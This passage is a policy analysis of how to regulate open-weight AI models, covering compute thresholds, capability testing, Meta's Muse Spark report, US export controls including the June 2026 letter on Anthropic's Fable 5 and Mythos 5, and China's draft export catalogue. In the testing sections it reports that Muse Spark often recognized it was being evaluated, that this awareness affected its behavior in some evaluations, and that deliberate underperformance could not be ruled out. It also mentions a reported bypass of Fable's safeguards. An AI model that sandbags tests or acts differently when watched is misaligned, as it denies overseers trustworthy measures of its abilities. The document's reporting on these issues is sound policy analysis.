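At that rate, the compute needed to train a model with a given capability falls from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two, which is less than DeepSeek-V3 used. It drops below the EU's threshold after about fifteen months. The rate is uncertain and surely differs between capabilities, but a slower one only delays the drop. At threefold a year, 10^26 becomes 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. Meanwhile, the compute used to train an existing model doesn't change, so Llama 3.1 405B will always be above 10^25, however weak it comes to look.

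Some of the most capable models already fall below the 10^26 threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said people tend to overestimate the figure and many of the models were far below the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the totals include the later stages of training. California's law counts those stages too, so a Claude model under 10^26 is not a "frontier model" under that law, even if it is one of the most capable in the world.

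The threshold still has some use. A reply to backslashN points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. California also attaches some duties to the developer, so a company that has trained one model above the threshold keeps those duties even if its next model falls below it. A developer that has never crossed the threshold has no such duties. If it could match Anthropic's efficiency, it could publish the weights of a very strong model without California's law applying.

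Distillation makes it even easier to stay under a compute threshold. Suppose a developer takes an open model with 70 billion parameters, all active, and trains it on 10 billion tokens generated by a stronger model. The formula gives 4.2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.04% of the EU's threshold. The new model won't match the stronger model at everything, but it may gain a particular skill with very little compute. The AI Act's recitals say that operations spent generating synthetic training data should count toward the total. But a developer who buys text through another company's API may not know how many operations were used to generate it.

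The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which the state later amended, instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing costs exceeded $5 million. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million, or about $1.7 million for every 10^24 operations. At that rate, the training in the example would cost about $7,000, plus whatever the developer paid for the stronger model's text.

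None of these rules counts the computing used to run a model after training. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so ten million tokens from DeepSeek-V3 take about 7.4 × 10^17 operations, less than a millionth of what its training took. A user can have the model reason at great length, or attempt a task hundreds of times and keep the best result, without changing the model's position relative to the threshold. The developer of a closed model can cap how much each customer uses, but a user who downloads the weights is limited only by how much computing they can afford.

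### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold doesn't go out of date in this way, because it depends on what the finished model can do, not on how the developer made it. Its weakness lies in the tests used to measure capability. The most direct tests simulate an attack. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes a version in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps in making a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

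Trials like this need a lot of people. Suppose 50 novices work with the model and 50 without it, and 35% succeed with it compared with 20% without. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 17 points in either direction, so the model might not help, or it might add 30 points. Developers therefore rely heavily on cheaper tests that the model takes on its own, such as exam questions and hacking exercises.

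It makes sense to test a hosted model as a whole service, including its refusals and monitoring, but if a company is going to publish the weights, its testers have to assume that these safeguards will be gone. Refusals also hide what a model can do. Meta could not include Claude Opus 4.6 in a comparison of chemical and biological skills because the model refused too many of the questions. Once testers have got past the refusals, they should fine-tune the model on relevant material, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, connect it to a search engine and other tools, and give it many attempts. How far they should go depends on how much money and skill they think an attacker would have, and that assumption can determine whether a model passes.

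### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

After years of publishing the weights of its main models, the Llama series, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses the model under the company's own framework. In tests without safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the model would materially contribute to the chemical and biological threats the framework describes, so it treated the model as "high risk" in that area. It rated the risks from hacking and loss of control as "moderate or lower".

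Meta then released the model inside its Meta AI assistant. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor potentially threatening users over time. With these safeguards, it rated the remaining chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower too. If Meta had published the weights, only the refusal training would have carried over, and downloaders could have removed it. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing" (Chavez, 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*).

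Meta's own results make the decision look less clear-cut. The company ran some of its weapons-related tests on three open models, which it does not name. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, against 53.3 for the best of the three. The same open model scored higher on biological threats, 56.3 to 50.0, and the two tied at 92.0 on a test of carrying out an operation. A threshold based on comparison with open models might well have cleared Muse Spark on biology. The scores are for Muse Spark "as-is", so they may understate what an attacker could get out of it with fine-tuning.

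It is hard to know how much the test results influenced Meta, which also had commercial reasons to keep its best model closed. But the results would have made an open release increasingly hard to justify. By July, when Meta published its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), it could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either.

### What the tests can miss

A good test result proves that a model has an ability, but a bad one is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or given it poor tools. Models can also recognize that they are being tested. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Muse Spark did so more often than any model it had examined before. Meta then found signs that this awareness had affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. It found too little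 evidence to conclude that the model was deliberately underperforming on its dangerous-capability tests, but conceded that behavioral tests alone can't rule out a model strategic enough to make its results look credible. Fine-tuning the model on the tested task should help somewhat, since the training rewards it for doing its best.

Tests also become less useful for telling models apart as scores rise. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a well-known exam published in 2020. The best model scored 43.9% at publication, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. If a legislature had set its threshold for dangerous models at 85% in 2020, the rule would have covered nearly every serious model within a few years.

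Benchmark saturation matters most when a developer has to show that a model is safe enough to release. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, leading companies justify releases partly by showing that the risk is below some upper limit, and they are running out of tests that can show this. The essay suggests using unsolved problems instead. Success on those would be informative but would come too late to serve as a warning, and failure would not rule out harms that require much less capability. A rule that allowed publication only when tests excluded serious danger would therefore become a ban on capable models once the tests were too easy, whether or not the models were dangerous.

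OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants laboratories to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure that no model can max out in this way. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the main phase of its training, and developers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on this figure would catch a developer who reached the same quality with less computing. However, as Kaplan notes, the figure does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan also thinks developers could game it easily. An open-weight developer could make it hard to check by publishing only the finished model, since later training alters how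 a model predicts ordinary text.

A legal threshold would also need testers who could examine a model before release and whose results the developer could not overrule. Meta judged Muse Spark by its own standard and mostly by its own tests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They cited Meta as an example of poor disclosure because it had recently published the weights of its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own framework. Meta has since promised to publish reports explaining its decisions and where its tests fell short, which is a clear improvement but still a company's promise about its own products.

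### Comparing a model with its rivals

Defining the threshold relative to existing open models avoids some of these problems. Testers only have to decide whether a new model is more capable than the models people can already download, not how much capability is too much. The January 2025 US rule exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. Applied to open releases, the same standard would let risk build up through many small steps, as a test of marginal risk does.

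China's draft uses a top-ten ranking instead. A top ten always has ten members, even if all of them are harmless or the next twenty are dangerous. The drafters would also have to choose a ranking and decide whether four versions of one company's model take up four places. 荣 puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the top ten, but CAISI found it about eight months behind the leading models in general ability, so a list that counted every American release separately might leave it out.

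Under a relative threshold, such as one covering the ten best models, a model stops being restricted once enough newer models outrank it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores on its combined index began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024. At that pace, a model may stay in the top ten for only months, and its developer could then publish the same weights. A relative threshold therefore delays release, which helps only if defenders use the time.

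### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and basing the decision on other evidence. Few defenders of these thresholds believe that the number of operations used to train a model measures how dangerous it is.

Much of the case for compute thresholds is right. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing a model will need, because it has to reserve the chips. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists, and it would be unreasonable to require everyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons. A high threshold also spares small developers, because few of them could afford to train a model that reaches it. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, 10^25 operations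 cost about $17 million and 10^26 about $170 million.

A compute filter can miss important models, as DeepSeek-V3 and most of the 2026 Claude models show. Missing an open-weight model is worse than missing a hosted one because nobody can recall the weights, which is a good argument for a lower threshold for open releases. A threshold of 10^24 operations would have caught V3. But that much compute costs only about $1.7 million at DeepSeek's price, which many startups can afford, and each year's efficiency gains would justify lowering the threshold further. Eventually the filter would select so many models that it no longer saved anyone much work.

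The threshold can reasonably be lower if developers who cross it only have to notify a regulator, because covering a harmless model by mistake then creates little burden. A license requirement could delay the same model for months. The Commission can exempt models above the threshold and designate models below it, but this power helps less with open weights, because designating a model after its release imposes duties on the provider without recalling the copies already downloaded.

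Most of these rules include a way to change their thresholds. The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure, and California's law requires a state agency to recommend changes to its definitions every year. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has said it will remove outdated technologies from its list, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Dropping older technologies makes sense for a country protecting a technological lead, because older models are no longer worth guarding and the threshold can rise as models improve. A rule meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of circulation has to lower its compute threshold over time, because the ability takes less compute to achieve every year and remains just as dangerous.

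## United States export controls and the exclusion for published material

US export law does not currently restrict open-weight AI models, because Commerce Department regulations exclude material that is already public. The department could narrow this exclusion without new legislation, since the exclusion is itself a regulation. The department also already licenses exports of sensitive software and know-how, so export law looks like the easiest place to set a licensing threshold for AI models.

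### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government require a license to export goods, software or technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that power through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains the definitions that matter most for AI models.

A company first has to work out whether an item is "subject to" the regulations. Nearly everything in the United States is, and so is anything of American origin, wherever it is. Some foreign-made items are too, if their makers used certain American technology or equipment. But not every item subject to the regulations needs a license. Whether it does depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

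BIS assigns control numbers to the items that concern it most. It created the number 4E091 for model weights, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. All other items fall into a residual class called EAR99. Companies can usually export these items freely unless the destination is under embargo or the recipient or use is forbidden.

An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the country. A developer that copies unpublished weights from Texas to a data center in Dublin has exported them, unless the files stay encrypted from end to end, nobody else has the key, and the developer does not deliberately store them in a country under a US arms embargo.

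An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in the United States reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an Indian citizen on a work visa opens a file of unpublished weights in San Francisco, and the weights are controlled technology, the employer has exported them to India. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, so showing them the same file is not an export. The regulations call revealing technology in this way a "release", which is different from releasing a model to the public.

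This "deemed export" rule covers source code, the instructions that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

BIS can also notify a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a license. This "is informed" letter takes effect immediately and doesn't require the public consultation that a regulation can involve (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one about an AI model.

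### The exclusion for published material

Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Published material is not subject to the regulations, so it needs no license for export to any country. Ways to publish include putting material in a public library, distributing it at an open conference and posting it on a website that anyone can visit.

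Open weights fit this description closely. A developer that uploads a model to Hugging Face for anyone to download has posted it on a public website, and people who download it can usually pass it on.

Some terms of use are harder to classify. If an American developer adopted the terms that Moonshot AI uses for Kimi K3, large hosting companies would need a separate agreement before selling access to the model. Those terms would limit one commercial use but would not stop people from sharing copies, so the weights would probably still count as published. Terms that barred downloaders from sharing the weights would restrict further dissemination, so the exclusion would probably not apply.

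The exclusion has two exceptions, both made by BIS through regulation. Published encryption software remains subject to the regulations unless it meets certain criteria. Files posted on the internet also remain subject to them if a computer-controlled machine can use the files directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver. The gun exception is a close precedent for weights because it covers files that are ready to put into a machine, as a weights file is ready to load into a computer. It does not cover printed instructions for making a gun.

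### Control number 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created control number 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Exporting these weights to any country required a license. Companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, were exempt if they met security conditions. For most other recipients, BIS would review license applications with a presumption of denial. Foreign employees of companies from the United States or the 18 partners could work with the weights without a deemed-export license.

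The rule also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export law. It placed no new restrictions on access to hosted models. BIS expected people worldwide to keep using the best models through apps and APIs while the weights stayed in secure locations.

BIS chose training compute because it considered compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. For models above the threshold, it feared that a terrorist group might gain an advanced model's full capabilities permanently through a single theft of the weights, and could copy the weights anywhere.

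All of that applies even more strongly to weights that a developer publishes. BIS nevertheless excluded published weights, for reasons that depended on the state of the field in early 2025. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It concluded that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks, which it promised to keep monitoring. It cited benefits to small groups studying safety and defenses against cyberattacks, small companies that had built leading translation tools on open models, and governments that could examine the models for themselves.

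Two further exclusions followed from the one for published weights. The first covered closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. The second let a company train a published model further in private and export the result without a license, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

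Suppose the best published model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and matching it would take the same. The allowance for further training would then be 3.75 × 10^25 operations, and the rule would have sorted models like this:

| Model | Controlled? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any model with published weights | No | Published |
| Closed, 8 × 10^25 operations | No | Below 10^26 |
| Closed, 1.2 × 10^26 | No | Less compute than matching the best published model takes |
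| Closed, 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Above both lines |
| Best published model plus 3 × 10^25 of private training | No | Within the allowance |
| Best published model plus 6 × 10^25 of private training | Yes | Beyond the allowance |

Under the rule, a developer that wanted to sell a copy of the fourth model to one bank in Brazil would have faced a presumption of denial, but it could have published the same weights for everyone in the world, including the bank, without a license. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes this gap, which left most open development outside the controls. The criticism is logically fair, but few companies would give away their most valuable asset to avoid a license application, and in early 2025 the companies that published weights did not have the strongest models.

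BIS never enforced the rule. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, but on May 13 the Trump administration's BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying that it "stifled American innovation" (quoted in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes what followed as a policy of non-enforcement. But the paragraph on foreign-made weights was still printed in the regulations in August 2026. Companies have had no reason to apply for licenses under the rule since the announcement.

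If BIS revived 4E091 as written, the control would not cover some of the strongest closed models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, puts most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, below 10^26 training operations. BIS would also need to reassess the benefits and risks of open weights. The best open models now trail the best closed ones only by months, and Kimi K3 can carry out attacks that no open model could when BIS made its original assessment.

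### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government next used export law against a model on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter covered the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both of which were closed. From then on, Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer them "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

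Anthropic understood this as an order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein reports the government's version as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a working cyberweapon possible, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that a tester had found a narrow gap that exposed a handful of minor software flaws. The company said that the government already knew about those flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic was in effect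 arguing that Fable's marginal risk was small.

In a June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a license (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed under the original order. On June 30, he lifted the license requirement for both models, ending a standoff that had lasted 18 days, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

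### Is access an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on the part of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on section 744.22(b) of the regulations. That section lets BIS require a license for an item subject to the regulations when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for this concern, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used the section to require a license for every foreigner in every country.

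The government's harder problem is that Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, not the model. Rozenshtein therefore distinguishes three things such an order might restrict: the weights, dangerous answers, and access to the running model.

Weights are the easiest item to bring under export controls because they are the technology itself. An order on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users. The company might have needed some of those employees to fix the fault that worried the government.

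There is also a case for controlling a model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If an answer explains how to build such an item, it may be controlled technology, and the user abroad has clearly received it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* urges regulators to address this. The argument seems sound for some answers, but it does not justify stopping a French student from using Fable to correct an essay, unless the safeguards are so poor that nobody can separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Lutnick's letter also named the models rather than a category of answers, and it did not identify a controlled item that they would help someone make.

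On the remaining issue, access, most of the legal material favors Anthropic. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It explained in 2016 that technology is not revealed merely because someone could access it. Its 2025 rule did not restrict access through programming interfaces. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

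The government's best reply is that a rival may be able to distill a model, copying a good part of its ability by collecting its answers. Access would then begin to resemble a transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reconstructing source code from object code, which a skilled engineer can laboriously do, yet the deemed-export rule still leaves object code out. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because distillation may be much more practical than that reconstruction. Even so, the risk of distillation would support limits on customers who send suspiciously large numbers of requests better than a ban on all foreigners.

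The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have been able to rely on the exclusion for published material. That looks doubtful, because the exclusion requires the technology itself to be available to the public, and the millions of people who could use Fable as a service could not download it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later Lutnick withdrew the requirement Legion was challenging, which made the case much less urgent.

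### What the order means for open weights

The June order does not show that BIS can restrict an open-weight model after its release. Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the regulations, and published weights are not. The order also worked only because Anthropic could switch off its models, and no developer can switch off downloaded copies.

Other developers noticed the contrast. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and marketed it as a model users could run without worrying about borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats this launch and two similar ones, in Brazil and Japan, as responses to Washington. The order may well have prompted the marketing, but it can't have prompted the development of the models, because training a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day.

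An American open-weight developer is more exposed before release, because its finished weights are unpublished and in the United States, which makes them subject to the regulations. BIS could send the developer a letter a week before the planned release and require a license for any export. BIS might find the risk of diversion easier to establish than it was for Fable, because anyone, including Chinese and Russian military intelligence, could download the weights once they were public.

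Such a letter's legal power to stop the release would depend on whether the weights were still controlled when they were uploaded. The developer would argue that posting a file on a public website is one of the listed ways to publish it, so the upload that makes the weights available abroad also takes them outside the regulations. BIS could reply that the weights were still controlled technology when they left the country.

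The developer seems to have the better argument. For controlled encryption software, BIS wrote a special definition under which making code available on a website that foreigners can reach is an export, unless the publisher takes adequate precautions. BIS would have had little need for that definition if posting any software already counted as an export. No similar definition exists for weights. But few companies would want to publish in defiance of a letter from the Secretary of Commerce, so the letter might prevent publication even if it were legally weak.

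The administration has so far shown little interest in trying this. According to Tech Brew, the White House's later framework for voluntary review of models before release covers only closed models. Forkast adds that the framework is not meant to restrict open models after release, though officials have indicated that the exclusion could change as the technology advances.

### A download for allies only

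An American developer that favors open models but worries about China might offer its weights to anyone in the United States and the 18 partner countries, and block everyone else. Under section 734.7, this compromise would probably give the developer the drawbacks of both open and closed release. The weights would not be published, because they would not be available to the public without restriction, so each foreign download would be an export. If a Chinese citizen opened the file at a university in London, that may be a second, deemed export to China.

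This currently has little practical effect, since BIS does not enforce a control number for weights and most recipients would not need a license. If BIS enforced 4E091 and the model was above its threshold, the developer would have to limit access to approved recipients who met the security conditions. It could avoid these requirements by making the weights available to everyone, so the rule would discourage cautious releases that fall between open and closed.

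The fifty university laboratories with copies of a gated model are in a similar position, although section 734.7 also covers some material that an author sends to researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends it to become public once it is accepted for publication. A developer that shares weights with laboratories as a step toward full release might try to rely on this provision, but one that never intends to publish them could not.

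Some users would also get around blocking by country. For certain encryption downloads, BIS has accepted precautions in which the website checks whether a foreign computer's address belongs to a government, warns the user that export controls apply, and makes the user confirm that the software is not for a government. These checks would stop a ministry employee who carelessly used a government connection, but an intelligence officer with a private connection would get through by giving a false confirmation.

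### A leaked closed model

Section 734.7 contains nothing about leaks, such as when someone steals the weights of a controlled closed model and posts them on a public website. On a literal reading, the weights are available to the public and therefore no longer subject to the regulations. On another reading, they are not available "without restrictions", because the owner still has legal rights against anyone who copies them.

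The thief is liable under either reading, because the original theft and any unlicensed transfer abroad happened before the weights were public. The choice of reading matters for people who handle the weights after the leak. If the exclusion does not apply, a security researcher in Ohio who sends the leaked file to a colleague in Toronto may have made an illegal export, even though the colleague could have found it with a search engine. If the exclusion does apply, a leak ends the controls on the model, which gives people who want it uncontrolled a reason to leak it.

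Under 4E091, if a leaked model counted as published and was the best in the world, every weaker closed model would also have become exempt. This makes some sense, since thieves would have less reason to steal weaker models. But the owners of those models would have lost the rule's protection because of someone else's bad security.

BIS could resolve this with a one-sentence rule that material counts as published only if its owner consented to publication. It could then add a separate exemption for people who only handle a file that is already widely available.

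### A notice instead of a license

The rules for encryption source code offer a less burdensome alternative to licensing. A programmer who publishes such code can take it outside the regulations by emailing the web address, or a copy of the code, to BIS and to a coordinator at the National Security Agency. The programmer does not need approval or have to wait for a reply. Since 2021, the email has been required only for code that uses non-standard cryptography.

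A similar rule for weights would require almost no work from developers. Someone publishing a model above a threshold would send BIS the link, the training compute and perhaps a summary of safety tests. BIS would then have a reliable list of powerful open models and a contact for each. It could include an allowance for fine-tuning, as it did in 4E091, so that people who compress or lightly modify a model would not have to file thousands of notices.

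A notice sent on the day of release can't prevent a harmful release. A notice requirement also needs some consequence for developers who ignore it. If developers of encryption code don't send the notice, the code stays subject to the regulations, where a control number applies to it. Weights that lost the exclusion today would mostly fall into the residual class and need no license for most destinations, so BIS would have to bring back a control number for weights before losing the exclusion would matter much.

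Requiring the notice 30 days in advance would give BIS a month to read the test results and send an "is informed" letter. The duty to notify and that power together would come close to a licensing system, but without the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that a legislature might insist on. Developers who would accept a notice rule on its own have good reason to ask what the government may do after it receives the notice.

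### What BIS could change and what needs Congress

BIS has legal authority to control more than its regulations now cover, so it could bring open weights under control by adding a third exception to section 734.7, alongside those for encryption and guns, for published weights above some threshold. It would also need a control number with a license requirement, and it would be wise to define posting weights online as an export, as it did for encryption software. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could use a temporary class of control numbers, 0Y521, while it worked out permanent criteria.

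None of this would require a vote in Congress. The 2018 Act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and hear comments before adopting it. BIS used that exemption in January 2025, when its rule took effect before the comment period had ended. Developers could still challenge a new rule in court, most likely by arguing that publishing weights is a form of speech.

In practice, BIS would be licensing model releases. A public download is available in every country, so a developer without permission to export worldwide could not publish the model openly.

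Export law would still have limits that only Congress could remove. Giving the weights to another American inside the United States is not an export, so BIS could not stop a developer from distributing a model to verified citizens and permanent residents. A single recipient could then post the file. Congress would also have to act to create a clear power over foreign access to hosted models, which is the purpose of the Remote Access Security Act.

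Congress could also protect open weights by writing the exclusion for published material into the 2018 Act, so that BIS could no longer remove it by regulation. Published weights are free of export controls because BIS has chosen not to control them, and a developer planning a release two years from now cannot be sure that this will still be the case. Sanctions law already has a similar protection. By statute, the president cannot use emergency economic powers, on which most sanctions rest, to restrict "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay notes that export law has no equivalent.

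Critics doubt that an exception for weights would achieve much. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would probably be porous and would reduce US innovation and influence. It recommends instead matching how a model is released to the risk it poses. The objection is strongest for models that foreign developers would soon equal. BIS cited foreign availability as a reason not to control the weights of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have since made many more capable weights available from abroad.

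Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a position between the two. Developers lose control once they publish, he writes, but export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". The regulations support the first claim. The last chokepoint in export law for the weights themselves is the period between the end of training and the upload, when a single American company holds every copy. Afterward, BIS can still control the chips that people need to run the largest models, which would limit the use of Kimi K3 more than that of a model that fits on a laptop.

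## China's draft controls on exporting large models

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so Chinese export rules could affect the supply of these models more than American rules do. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed controls on exporting large models. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026) would exempt models that are already public. A company publishing a new model above certain thresholds would apparently need an export license, which MOFCOM promises to grant almost automatically.

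### The catalogue and the ordinary license

China's export rules sort technologies into three groups. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a license to export restricted ones. They may export everything else freely but must register the contract. The two ministries list the prohibited and restricted technologies in a catalogue, which they have revised several times since 2001.

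The catalogue partly protects industries in which China leads. Its July 2025 revision added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research center at Georgetown University, interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

The ordinary license for a restricted technology requires two rounds of approval under the State Council's regulations on technology imports and exports:

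1. The exporter applies to the commerce authorities, who review the application together with the science and technology authorities. They have 30 working days to decide.
2. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent. Only then may the exporter hold substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer and sign a contract.
3. The exporter submits the signed contract and a list of the technical materials it will hand over. The authorities have another 15 working days to grant or refuse the license, and the contract takes effect on the day they grant it.

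The two reviews can take up to nine weeks, plus the time spent on negotiations. This procedure suits a factory selling a production process to a foreign partner, but it makes little sense for a developer uploading weights to Hugging Face, because the developer has no buyer to negotiate with and no contract to submit. China would need a different procedure to license open releases.

### What the draft would add

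The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26.

Two of the AI entries depend on what data a developer used. A company could not export a model that was trained on China's "core data" and provides services, and it would need a license to export one trained on "important data". These are legal categories for data that bear on national security, with core data the more sensitive. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the industry researcher Zhao Qiuyan summarizes the rule as prohibiting "core large models" and restricting "important" ones. Both words describe the training data rather than the model's capability, so the ban would cover a small model trained on core data but not a very large one trained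 on ordinary web text.

The entry that matters most for open weights restricts the core technology of large models. By 荣's account, it covers models that meet any one of three conditions: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Some secondary reports write the compute figure as "10e26", which in computer notation would mean 10^27, ten times as much. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, also gives 10^26, so the lower figure is almost certainly right. The commentary lists the same three measures without specifying whether one is enough, so 荣's explicit account is the better guide on this point.

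Other entries cover software agents, chip design and the technology for connecting clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. According to 荣, planning technology for agents is restricted if it can break a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. A developer that publishes a model with software for running it as an agent might therefore need to check two entries, and the software could exceed a threshold even if the model exceeded none.

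The draft would also prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), MOFCOM's reasons are that such technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defense and government systems, and could endanger everyone if malicious groups acquired it.

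The draft's effect on open-weight releases depends heavily on how broadly officials read the malicious-code entry. Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model, but British and American testers found that it could attack small, weakly defended networks. If officials counted that ability as malicious-code technology, Moonshot AI could not get a license to publish a similar model, because no license is available for a prohibited export. A narrower reading, limited to specialized tools and methods, fits better with MOFCOM's promise of easy licenses for open releases, but the entry would then do little about the hacking ability of general-purpose models.

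### When a release becomes an export

MOFCOM counts an activity as a technology export if it moves restricted technology out of China. The ministry's spokesperson applied this test to several ways of doing business abroad. The table combines the spokesperson's answers with the terms of the announcement.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
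| Puts a lightweight model on users' devices abroad | Outside the controls |
| Shares a model whose weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic license |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic license |
| Installs an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary license |
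| Exports a model trained on core data | Prohibited |

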